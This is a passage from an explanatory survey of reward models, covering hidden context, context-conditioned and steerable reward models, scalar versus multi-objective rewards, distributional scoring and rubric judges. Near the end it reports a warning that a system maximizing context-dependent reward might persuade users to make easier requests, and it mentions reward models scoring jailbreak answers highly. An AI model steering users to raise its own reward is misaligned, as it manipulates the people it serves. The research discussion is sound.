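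Showing a language model the conversation doesn't always improve its ratings. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of harmless news comments that lacked the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10%. Because deeper replies address people more often, the model's labels showed toxicity rising as a discussion went on, while human labels showed a slight decline. Showing the model the previous comment made this error larger.

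### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses a word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions the word itself. Similarly, an insult uses a slur, while a sentence condemning the slur mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies counterspeech, which often repeats a hateful or false claim to reject it.

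One study tested language models on hateful statements and on experts' replies to those statements. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies and labeled 8.9% of them as hate speech. Across hate speech and misinformation, it was more likely to wrongly flag a reply when it had mistaken mention for use (15.8%, compared with 4.5% for other replies). The models tested are now old.

Like the invented term from earlier, the same phrase can be harmful or useful, but the reply usually contains enough context to show which. The words "the charge that" before a stereotype are often enough to show that the writer is mentioning it rather than using it. Mention is also less common than use, and the researchers chose these examples because they were difficult, so the error rates don't show how often the distinction matters in ordinary text.

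### Which prompts depend on context

The direct counts are small. In about 5% to 8% of preference pairs, people disagreed and the prompt had two valid interpretations. Context changed roughly 5% to 7% of toxicity labels. The 5% to 8% range excludes disputes over length or technical level that context also caused, so the true share for chatbot answers could be much higher. Even so, these studies do not show that context usually reverses people's preferences.

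Context probably matters most when the right answer depends on facts about the asker, such as their health, budget or expertise, or when the request leaves out what it refers to, as in "What is the best team in the league?" Malaviya and colleagues classified 18% of their benchmark prompts as incomplete in this way and 19% as subjective, with some prompts in both groups. People also disagree about answers to creative writing prompts and borderline requests that a chatbot might refuse, though there the relevant context is often the judge's own taste or standards.

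Context hardly matters when a question has one correct answer and only one of the responses gives it. Malaviya and colleagues put 27% of the prompts in a category for questions with a specific, concise answer. If both responses are correct, how much detail readers want may still depend on their purpose. The experts who compared research reports agreed most about law and science and least about the arts and daily life, but the difference was moderate. Their agreement was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

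Missing context matters most for subjective prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models' scores for answers to that question are therefore a poor guide to how often missing context matters in everyday use.

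## Do reward models use context when it is supplied?

The simplest remedy for missing context is to write it down. A reward model takes the whole prompt as input, so a developer can add a sentence about who is asking and why without changing the model. This helps only if the added sentence moves the scores in the right direction. Pitis and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether it does in 2024. The one earlier set of comparisons with stated contexts was of little use for testing this, because the same response was usually preferred with or without the context.

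The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is meant to hold in every conceivable circumstance. Many of the judgements annotators make, perhaps most, are not basic. Which of two answers about etiquette is better, for instance, may depend on the country.

### Two sources of error

In this model, a response's utility depends on the user's intent, meaning what the user wants, rather than on the prompt. Someone with intent i prefers response A to response B with probability σ(u(i, A) − u(i, B)). The prompt expresses only part of this intent, so an annotator has to guess the rest. Each piece of added context rules out some of the possible intents.

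Suppose the true context is c and the reward model assumes context g. Let Δ be the true gap in utility between two responses and D the model's estimate of it. Then

|Δ(c) − D(g)| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(g)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make in the correct context. The second is the change in its estimate caused by assuming the wrong context. Suppose A is truly better by 2. The model would estimate +1.5 in the correct context, but it assumes the wrong one and estimates −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from scoring and 2.5 from assuming the wrong context. Better scoring within each context could remove only the 0.5.

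The right-hand side is an upper bound because the two errors can cancel. If the model's estimates were +1 in the right context and +2 in the wrong one, the bound would be 2 but the actual error would be 0. Pitis and colleagues also prove a version for a model that assigns probabilities to several contexts. In that version, an error in a context's probability matters more when the model scores the responses far apart in that context.

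A more detailed context makes responses easier to score but is itself harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context could be "the preferred response is A". Scoring would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as deciding which response is preferred. Inferring context first is useful only if a fairly general context, such as the reader's profession, can determine which response is better in many comparisons.

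### Preferences that flip

To test scoring in a known context, the team built a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal, with more than 20,000 judgements arranged in pairs. Both judgements in a pair compare the same two responses to the same prompt, but the contexts differ, and the response that is better in one context is worse in the other. A model that ignores the context gets one judgement in each pair right and the other wrong.

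One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers vitamin C, manganese and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The second covers sales, market reach and supply chains. In one version of the data, the context is a criterion, either that the essay should use verified nutritional and historical facts or that it should consider the economic impact on the food industry. In the other version, the context is a scenario in which a high school student is writing for either a nutrition class or a business studies competition.

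The table gives the percentage of judgements that each model got right:

| Judge | No context | Stated criterion | Stated scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a reward model | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral RM, a reward model | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral RM after training on such data | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| People (100 samples) | – | 97 | 95 |

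UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary reward models that return one number and were not specially trained to read contexts. When the context stated a criterion, they still used it most of the time. Scenarios were harder for them to use, presumably because the model first has to infer what someone such as a nutrition teacher would want.

The 98.5% is inflated because the test items came from the same process as the training items. A fairer test used 918 comparisons from another team's data, where the context was a system prompt (standing instructions to a chatbot). On that test, the trained model scored 78.7%, compared with 67.9% for Mistral RM before the extra training and 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

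GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, which is in English and contains only single-turn conversations. Pitis and colleagues designed the items so that people would agree on the answer, and they acknowledge that this made the test rather easy. The quality is also uneven. Each response in the pizza example is a single paragraph, although the user asked for five.

### Contexts that ask for bad answers

Both responses in these pairs are meant to be good, so the context only has to decide between responses of similar quality. The team also tried contexts that should reverse a clear preference. They took 1,000 comparisons from Arena and told the reward models that the user wanted examples of bad responses and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would have disagreed with the original voters most of the time.

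UltraRM still agreed with them 71.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 77.1% without the instruction. The specially trained model agreed 51.8% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%. UltraRM did respond to the same instruction on a second dataset, where its agreement fell from 88.8% to 46.7%.

The weakness matters for ordinary requests too, even though few developers want a reward model that favours bad answers. When someone filling in a form wants only "Paris", a reward model that has learned to score detailed answers higher must score the short answer above the detailed one. A model can fail to do this even if it uses context well when the two answers would otherwise score almost the same.

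### Inferring a user's profile

Since users rarely describe themselves, the team tested whether a model could work out a user's profile from their choices. They invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the test pairs as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a profile based on between 2 and 32 of a user's choices, and the specially trained reward model used that profile as context.

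Without any profile, the reward model matched the users' choices 52.8% of the time on average. This rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 69.6% with eight, 76.2% with 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. One user's tastes were so opposed to the model's defaults that agreement started at 31.3%, but it reached 76.4% with 32 choices. Another user's agreement rate rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%.

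These users were unusually easy to read, because GPT-4 Turbo played each of them and then inferred their profiles. Real people are less consistent.

### Reward models that follow written standards

Later work trained reward models to take the judge's standards as an input. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. One favours clear, concise language without jargon. They used 150 principles to train an 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, and kept the other 50 for a test called RABench.

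For the test, ten language models answered each prompt, and four language models ranked the answers by how well each one followed a principle. Two people checked each ranking and agreed with each other 89% of the time. The team kept the 1,002 rankings that both accepted, which contain nearly 32,000 pairs of answers.

RewardAnything reads the principle and all the candidate answers together, writes out its reasoning and then scores each answer. It put 81.9% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1 and between 63.0% and 71.4% for three conventional reward models. However, GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges whose rankings defined the right order, and RewardAnything's training labels came from a similar process, so both had an advantage. A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%.

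Yu and colleagues also changed the principle while keeping the comparisons the same. The hardest pairs in RM-Bench, an existing benchmark, set a short correct answer against a detailed wrong one. RewardAnything preferred the correct answer 82.5% of the time when the principle covered only accuracy, 60.7% when it weighted accuracy and length equally, and 20.5% when it covered only length. Unlike UltraRM in the test with bad answers, RewardAnything departed from its default preference when the instructions required it.

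General-purpose reward models still struggle when the prompt describes a situation instead of stating a rule. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 of them, including large language models acting as judges, on 1,097 items. Each item has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each written to suit one response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop.

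The best scalar model, a newer Skywork model, preferred the suitable response in 70.0% of pairs. It ranked that response first of the four 49.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best large language model ranked it first about as often (49.3%). Zhou and Li also rephrased each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The Skywork model ranked all four responses in the same order across the three wordings in 58% of cases, compared with only 16% for the large language model.

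The scores are probably lower than in the 2024 test because the four responses differ mainly in style, which makes the items harder. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and people might also disagree about some of them.

### Steering by example

A standard can be easier to show with examples than to describe. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Several teams have tried the same with reward models, using a person's past comparisons as the examples.

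Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a model that reads up to 64 comparisons before it scores a new response. It returns two numbers, a score and a measure of confidence. The difference between two scores gives the predicted preference, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Training also penalizes confident predictions, but less so as the number of comparisons grows. In the main setting, the ideal prediction for a recorded choice is about 92% after one comparison and about 99% after 16.

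The model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. That only matched a larger conventional reward model trained on the same preference data, which scored 70.2% with no examples. The conventional models the team tested did not improve when given the examples.

The steerable model's main advantage appeared when the standard changed. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in safety and honesty data, so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers. With enough examples, the model followed the reversed standard up to 89% of the time. When the team reversed only some of the 64 examples, the model followed the reversed standard on a similar share of new pairs, with an average difference of less than 8 percentage points.

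Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They trained small reward models (0.5 and 1 billion parameters) to read a user's past choices, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. After the swap, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

The models used the histories, but not to learn what the user liked. On one dataset, the histories raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognizing a user from their earlier questions.

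Their remedy is to turn each past choice into a small change to the model's weights. The change is proportional to

v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, and v is a direction related to higher scores. Swapping the labels reverses the sign, so the history then pushes the scores the other way by the same amount. With this method, 78% of predictions changed when the labels did, and accuracy on that dataset rose from 53% to 75%.

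The two results are compatible. Hong and colleagues used a larger model, and harmfulness is a more obvious standard than one person's taste. They also found that ordinary training on examples produced a model that followed mixed standards much less accurately. Examples in the prompt are evidently not enough without training that makes the model use their labels.

Choices alone may also not be enough to teach a model a person's preferences. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can't always learn a new person's preferences even from unlimited choices. If we record a choice as +1 when the person picks the higher-scoring answer and −1 otherwise, the average choice is 0.46 when the scores differ by 1 and 0.91 when they differ by 3. The average less than doubles when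 the gap triples, and the simplified network can't undo this compression for every possible person.

Their remedy is to record response times, which Halpern and colleagues also mention as a possible sign of how strongly people feel. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly proportional to the gap. For example, gaps of 1 and 3 give ratios of 2 and 6.

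In simulations with GPT-2, an early language model, accuracy was 92.5% for people like those in the training data and 69.4% for a new kind of person. Adding response times raised accuracy for the new kind of person to 87.5% and lowered it slightly for the others. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, response times raised accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5%, given 16 examples.

The proof is narrow in scope because, in the paper's model, enough varied choices contain the information needed to work out a person's preferences, and a more flexible network could in principle extract it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably. For long chatbot answers, response times would also include reading time.

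### When to set a preference aside

An accurate record of what someone likes can still mislead, because the preference may not apply in the current situation. *PairPref* tests this in chatbots, not reward models. Each of its 1,227 items has a remembered preference, a request and four possible replies, which stay the same across two situations. The preference should guide the answer in only one of them.

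In the first part of the test, the model chooses one of the four replies, which is close to a reward model's job. In the second, it writes its own. The table gives results for four of the eight models, in percent:

| Model | Chose to follow the preference when it applied | Chose to follow it when it didn't | Both choices right | Both written answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 66.4 | 9.3 |
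| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 57.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 23.6 | 3.6 |

Leading models in 2026 therefore take a stated situation into account when they choose between finished replies. When the researchers removed the situation, the difference between the first two columns almost disappeared in the five models they tested this way. But the best model still made at least one wrong choice in a third of the pairs.

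The models did much worse when writing their own replies than when choosing from a list. When writing, each of the eight models followed the user's preference in both situations in at least 71% of pairs. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the urn coffee from the list, but when writing freely it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. A stricter instruction about when to use memories raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 17.9% to 26.8%.

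A language model graded the written answers, and the researchers excluded pairs in which an answer hedged between two options. These exclusions don't explain the poor results, because the best models would have reached only about 30% even if every excluded pair had counted as a success.

### Who supplies the context?

Most of these tests supply the right context, but finding it is the hard part in practice. Pitis and colleagues came closest to testing the whole process, using Arena votes, which have no recorded context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, the accuracy of the three scalar reward models rose by only 1 to 2 points, to about 79%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the voter had picked, their accuracy rose to between 86% and 91%. The second result is inflated because a context written with knowledge of the voter's choice can reveal that choice,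 so the first is closer to what a developer could achieve.

Added context can also lower accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) leaves user profiles out of its standard tests because conventional reward models, which never saw profiles in training, were less accurate with them. A model that follows context faithfully will also follow bad context, as Hong and colleagues found with harmful examples, so whoever writes the context decides what counts as a good answer.

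Guessing the context wrong can be worse than not guessing. The average score for the invented term from earlier was 1.8 points too low for a lesson, but a model that mistakes a lesson (+2) for abuse (−4) scores it 6 points too low. The average has a mean squared error of 7.56, while each wrong guess has a squared error of 36, so guessing beats averaging only if more than 79% of the guesses are right. When the context is uncertain, a model can instead weight both contexts by their probability, as the general version of the bound describes.

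Pitis and colleagues suggest paying annotators to record the context they have in mind instead of ranking more ambiguous pairs. Developers could then train a separate model to infer context from prompts. The researchers expect this to need less data because they think there are fewer contexts worth distinguishing than possible responses, but their evidence for that comes from the five invented users.

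## Is the fault in the single number or in the missing context?

A reward model still returns one number per response when the context is written into the prompt. Critics of that number often combine two complaints. One is that the model scores responses without information about who is asking or why, which implies that one number would be enough if it had that information. The other is that people value some things that have no common scale, so one number would be misleading even if the model had complete information about the asker. Developers should collect more context if that is all that's missing, but they should change what the reward model returns if the number itself is at fault.

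### One number for one context

The case for a single number comes from utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, called axioms, on a person's preferences. In the list below, A, B and C can be guaranteed outcomes or gambles, such as a policy that gives one response 70% of the time and another 30%.

- Completeness: the person prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
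- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if both gambles otherwise give C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences can be represented by a utility function if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. The function gives each outcome a number, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Gambles can also be used to measure utility. If the best response is assigned 1 and the worst 0, a third response has a utility of 0.6 when the person finds it exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. The person's preferences determine everything about this scale except its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary.

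In the notation for hidden context, u(a, z) is the utility of response a in context z. If z is fixed, the theorem gives a function of the response alone, which is what a scalar reward model needs. If z varies, the theorem gives a different function for each context, each with its own zero and unit, and gives no rule for averaging them.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this idea. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a scalar signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. Their agent receives a reward at every step, and each reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. For this they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any first step t,

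u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. A first step may weaken a preference about what follows but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

Ordinary requests can break the fifth axiom. Suppose someone asks for two different jokes. Joke B is the better second joke if the first was A, but the preference reverses if the first was B, so no reward that depends only on the latest joke can express the request. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that there are tasks no such reward can express. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result, saying that every finite environment has at least one such task.

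The single number isn't to blame here. The reward for the second joke fails because it ignores the first. If h is everything that has happened so far, the reward

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

needs only the original four axioms. A chatbot's reward model reads the whole conversation, so it can score the second joke correctly with one number. This limit on scalar rewards is really a case of missing context.

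Abel and Ho add that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents, so two sets of numbers that produce the same preferences mean the same thing. A reward model's score therefore has a clear meaning only if it is clear whose preferences it represents, and in what situation.

Experiments support the claim that one number can be enough when the context is known. Pitis and colleagues trained a reward model on preference reversals, and the single number it returned was nearly always right when the prompt stated the context.

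### When values have no common scale

Preferences can break the axioms even when the context is fully known. Bowling and colleagues show that this happens with goals that include a limit. As an invented example, suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety margin is not negative:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

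A meets the limit and B doesn't, so the developer prefers A. Now suppose each policy gives C half the time. A mixed with C averages 0.5 on both measures. B mixed with C averages 1.5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which also meets the limit, so the developer now prefers the mixture with B. These preferences violate independence, so no set of scores can produce both. The problem arises only because the limit applies to an average over many responses, so it affects the training of a policy more than a labeler's choice between two answers.

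*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a broader case against the single number. It replies to a paper by David Silver and others, which argued that maximizing reward is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. Silver's team had said that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that there are reasonable compromises that no weighted sum can select.

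Suppose three responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for accuracy and kindness. Any weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 gives the third response 4 and at least one of the others 5 or more. Someone who wants neither quality to be very low would still choose the third. This is a sound objection to weighted sums but not to single numbers, because using the lower of each response's two scores gives 0, 0 and 4, which ranks the third response first.

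Suppose safety has strict priority over helpfulness, so that any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in helpfulness. If both qualities vary continuously, no single number can represent this order. If both are whole numbers from 0 to 10, 11 × safety + helpfulness ranks finished responses correctly, but it fails when outcomes are uncertain. A 5% chance of losing one point of safety lowers the expected score by only 0.55, so a policy that maximizes that score would accept the risk for one extra point of helpfulness, which strict priority forbids. A larger multiplier reduces the risk the policy would accept but doesn't eliminate it.

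A person with a strict priority can still rank every pair of options, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people sometimes can't. In its example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. Philosophers call such options incomparable, and they call values incommensurable when no common scale measures both.

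A small improvement shows the difference between incomparability and indifference. If the two countries were exactly equal in value, an extra $100 for moving to one of them would settle the choice, but if they are incomparable, it wouldn't. Numbers can't represent incomparability, because one number is always higher unless the two are equal, and then any increase in one breaks the tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can only encode goals that contain no incomparable or incommensurable values.

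One traditional defence of completeness is that incomplete preferences leave people open to exploitation. Someone with no preference between A and B might swap A for B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that an agent can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite these replies and conclude that rationality doesn't require completeness. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people.

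Preference data makes incomparable responses look like equal ones. Labelers normally have to pick one response, so if they can't compare the two, their choices may split about evenly, and the reward model learns nearly equal scores for both. A slight advantage such as neater formatting can then determine which response scores higher.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving mathematics homework, where people are willing to weigh one value against another, but object to using them for a general assistant. Even with a general assistant, people may still be able to rank two responses when they can't compare the options being discussed. Someone torn between moving to two countries may clearly prefer an answer that sets out the drawbacks of each move to one that recommends either. None of these papers measures how often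 people find two chatbot responses incomparable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that adding context to a scalar reward can create a new problem. If a system maximizes the sum of R(s, c) over time, where s is the state and c is the context, it has an incentive to seek contexts that yield high reward. It might, for example, persuade a user to make easier requests. This problem doesn't arise in single-turn RLHF, where the policy has no influence over the prompt, but it could in long conversations. They propose a system with complete preferences within any one sequence of contexts and no preferences between different sequences.

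### A choice still needs an order

A reward model could avoid some of these problems by returning more than one number, but someone or something still has to choose a response. Suppose a person asks how aspirin thins the blood. Response A scores 9 for precision and 4 for plain language, and response B scores 6 and 8. Neither is better on both, so the choice depends on the weights:

| Weights | Precision | Plain language | A | B |
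|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| A pharmacist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| A patient | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

A scalar reward model returns only the final scores, 7.0 and 6.8. These rank the two responses, but nobody can recover the separate quality scores from them. If a model returns all four quality scores, someone can apply the patient's weights later.

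This flexibility is the part of Vamplew and colleagues' argument most relevant to reward models. They argue that an agent can adapt quickly to changed priorities if it has separate rewards, but not if it sees only their total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly describe human decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options by each value, weigh the values against one another where they can, and then decide. A scalar reward model merges the first two stages.

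But a scalar model can also vary its weights. If the prompt says "I'm a pharmacist", the model can return 8.0 and 6.4. Separate scores have an advantage when the context arrives after scoring or comes from outside the prompt, such as from a setting the user can change.

If the pharmacist and the patient type exactly the same question and nobody records who they are, no kind of output can help. A reward model calculates its output from the prompt and the response. Identical inputs produce the same output for both people, whether it is a number, a distribution, a list of scores or a written comment. (Some models add randomness, but it is unrelated to who is asking.)

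### Distributions of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed returning a range of possible scores for each response, a method they call distributional preference learning. One version returns an average μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a normal curve. When a judge prefers a to b, the training loss is

−log Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²] ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A second version, called categorical, divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and returns a probability for each.

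The model isn't given the hidden context, but it can learn from the pattern of wins how widely a response's value varies. In the team's simulation, response 0.9 won half its comparisons with every response below 0.8, whether that response was good or bad. A single score predicts more wins against weak responses than against strong ones, while a wide distribution can predict about half against both. The method correctly gave wide distributions to the responses whose value depended on context.

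The team also used the distributions to measure hidden context across a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within a response's distribution).

An r² of 1 means that the prompt and response explain all the variation in utility, and lower values suggest hidden context. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for labels based on helpfulness, 0.77 for labels based on harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets of labels. Because 0.53 came from combined labels in one version and harmlessness labels alone in the other, r² is useful only for comparing datasets measured with the same method. A low r² can reveal that something is missing but doesn't identify it.

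The distributions made the model safer only when the team changed how it chose between responses. The table shows how often each method, trained on the combined data, scored a harmful response to a jailbreak above a safe one:

| Method | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
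| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one with the average score, but better with the 1st percentile, which is a nearly worst-case score. Both methods reduce the distribution to one number before the choice.

Such caution helps against jailbreaks but can be harmful elsewhere. The invented term from earlier scores −4 at the 1st percentile, which is its value when used as abuse, so a cautious model would always choose the bland word, even in a history lesson. The distribution shows that the term's value varies, but not which value applies in a given context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include distributional preference learning in their critique because every score in the distribution is still a point on one scale.

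People's ratings can cluster around two values, which a normal curve can't represent because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) represents such cases with a technique borrowed from image generation. A small network attached to a language model turns random noise into a score over several steps. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can take any shape.

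The team compared these spreads with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. About 24% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of these divisive responses, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. For helpfulness, the model's distributions were closer to the human ones than those of a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response. For correctness, the baseline did better on two of three measures.

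The spread was most useful for deciding when not to choose. When the team set aside the most uncertain 30% of decisions, accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points in tests of correctness and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on another benchmark. When the model had to choose every time, lowering the scores of responses with a wide spread improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

Wang and colleagues trained one version on 19 qualities. It averaged 66.2% across the benchmarks. A scalar Skywork model scored 76.9%, but Skywork had trained it on far more data. For ordinary scoring, Wang and colleagues average the samples and then the qualities, which brings the result back to a single number.

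### Separate scores for separate qualities

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, is an earlier attempt to score qualities separately. It rates each response on 19 qualities, including helpfulness and coherence, and a small network called a gate sets the weights for combining the scores based on the prompt. Users can still inspect the individual scores. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, however, ArmoRM averaged 62.3%, slightly below the 64.3% of the scalar model it was built on.

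Ordinary reward models also contain much of this information. Just before the output, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a set of learned weights W to get the score:

r = hW.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what h contains by freezing existing reward models and training simple classifiers to predict six qualities from h. Its benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

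The easier version has two labels per quality. On it, classifiers using FsfairX, a scalar reward model built on Llama 3, averaged 76.4%, while classifiers using Llama 3 before any reward training averaged 71.8%. Most of the information was therefore already in the base model, and preference training added a little. The largest gain was for correctness, from 61.8% to 69.8%.

Some of the high figures mean less than they appear to. Five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, probably because their classifiers gave every response the more common label. A classifier can also find information in h that the final score barely uses. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models often have difficulty capturing several qualities at once. Still, their results suggest that a scalar model encodes more about a response than its score shows, and that much of the loss happens in the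 last step.

### Written rubrics

A rubric makes the qualities explicit and can use different ones for each comparison. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use a general-purpose language model as the judge, with no extra training. The judge reads two responses, lists their important differences, and writes weighted criteria based on general guidelines. It then compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 to 2. The combined score is

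s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ,

where vₖ is the verdict on criterion k and wₖ is its weight.

In the aspirin example, suppose A gets +1 for precision and B's advantage in plain language counts as −1. If precision has a weight of 3 and plain language a weight of 1, s is 0.5 and A wins. Swapping the weights makes s −0.5, so B wins. Anyone can see why by reading the criteria. For training, the system compares each response with a reference response, adds the results of automatic checks such as word limits, and gives the policy a single number.

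With a judge of 235 billion parameters, the system averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 84.3% for the best scalar model, which had 8 billion. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, it averaged 82.6%, which was 5 points better than a scalar model built on the same base but slightly worse than the best scalar model. The rubrics therefore helped, but much of the lead came from the larger judge.

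Policies trained with the rubric system averaged 71.3 on five tests, against 68.4 for policies trained with a scalar reward model. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from one test, JudgeMark, and the score on a test of emotional intelligence fell by a point.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses the criteria before the judge sees any responses. The method learns a bank of criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs, concentrating on pairs it still gets wrong. For a new prompt, a small network selects six criteria, the judge compares the responses on each, and the result is again a weighted sum.

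They tested it on RubricBench, a set of difficult pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. The same language model was the judge in every row except the first:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 61.0% |
| Judge without a rubric | 55.2% |
| Judge with its own rubric | 59.0% |
| Judge with learned criteria | 82.8% |
| Judge with criteria written by people | 83.1% |

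A rubric alone made little difference, but better criteria brought a large improvement with the same judge and rubric format. Criteria give the judge standards, which are a form of context, so this result suggests that missing standards do more damage than using a single number. Human-written criteria were still better for safety, scoring 92.5% compared with 83.8% for learned criteria.

Both systems can miss the asker's situation. Sun and colleagues' selector uses only the prompt, so it would give the pharmacist and the patient the same six criteria. Jia and colleagues' judge also uses the responses, which can show that precision and plain language conflict, but not which one the asker needs.

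### Feedback in words

A single score also doesn't show where in a text the fault is. Suppose a 300-word answer is good except that it names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The labeler wants only that word to be less likely there, but in RLHF the labeler rejects the whole answer. The reward model has to infer the reason from many such choices, and the policy then has to learn which of several hundred tokens lowered its score. Language models already learn by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, so it would be more direct for the labeler to mark the wrong word.

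This objection is strongest for errors in a particular word or phrase. It is weaker when an answer omits a warning or is too long, because no single word is at fault. Marking a word also doesn't explain what is wrong with it. "Myocardial infarction" might be a good choice for a pharmacist but a poor one for a patient who would understand "heart attack".

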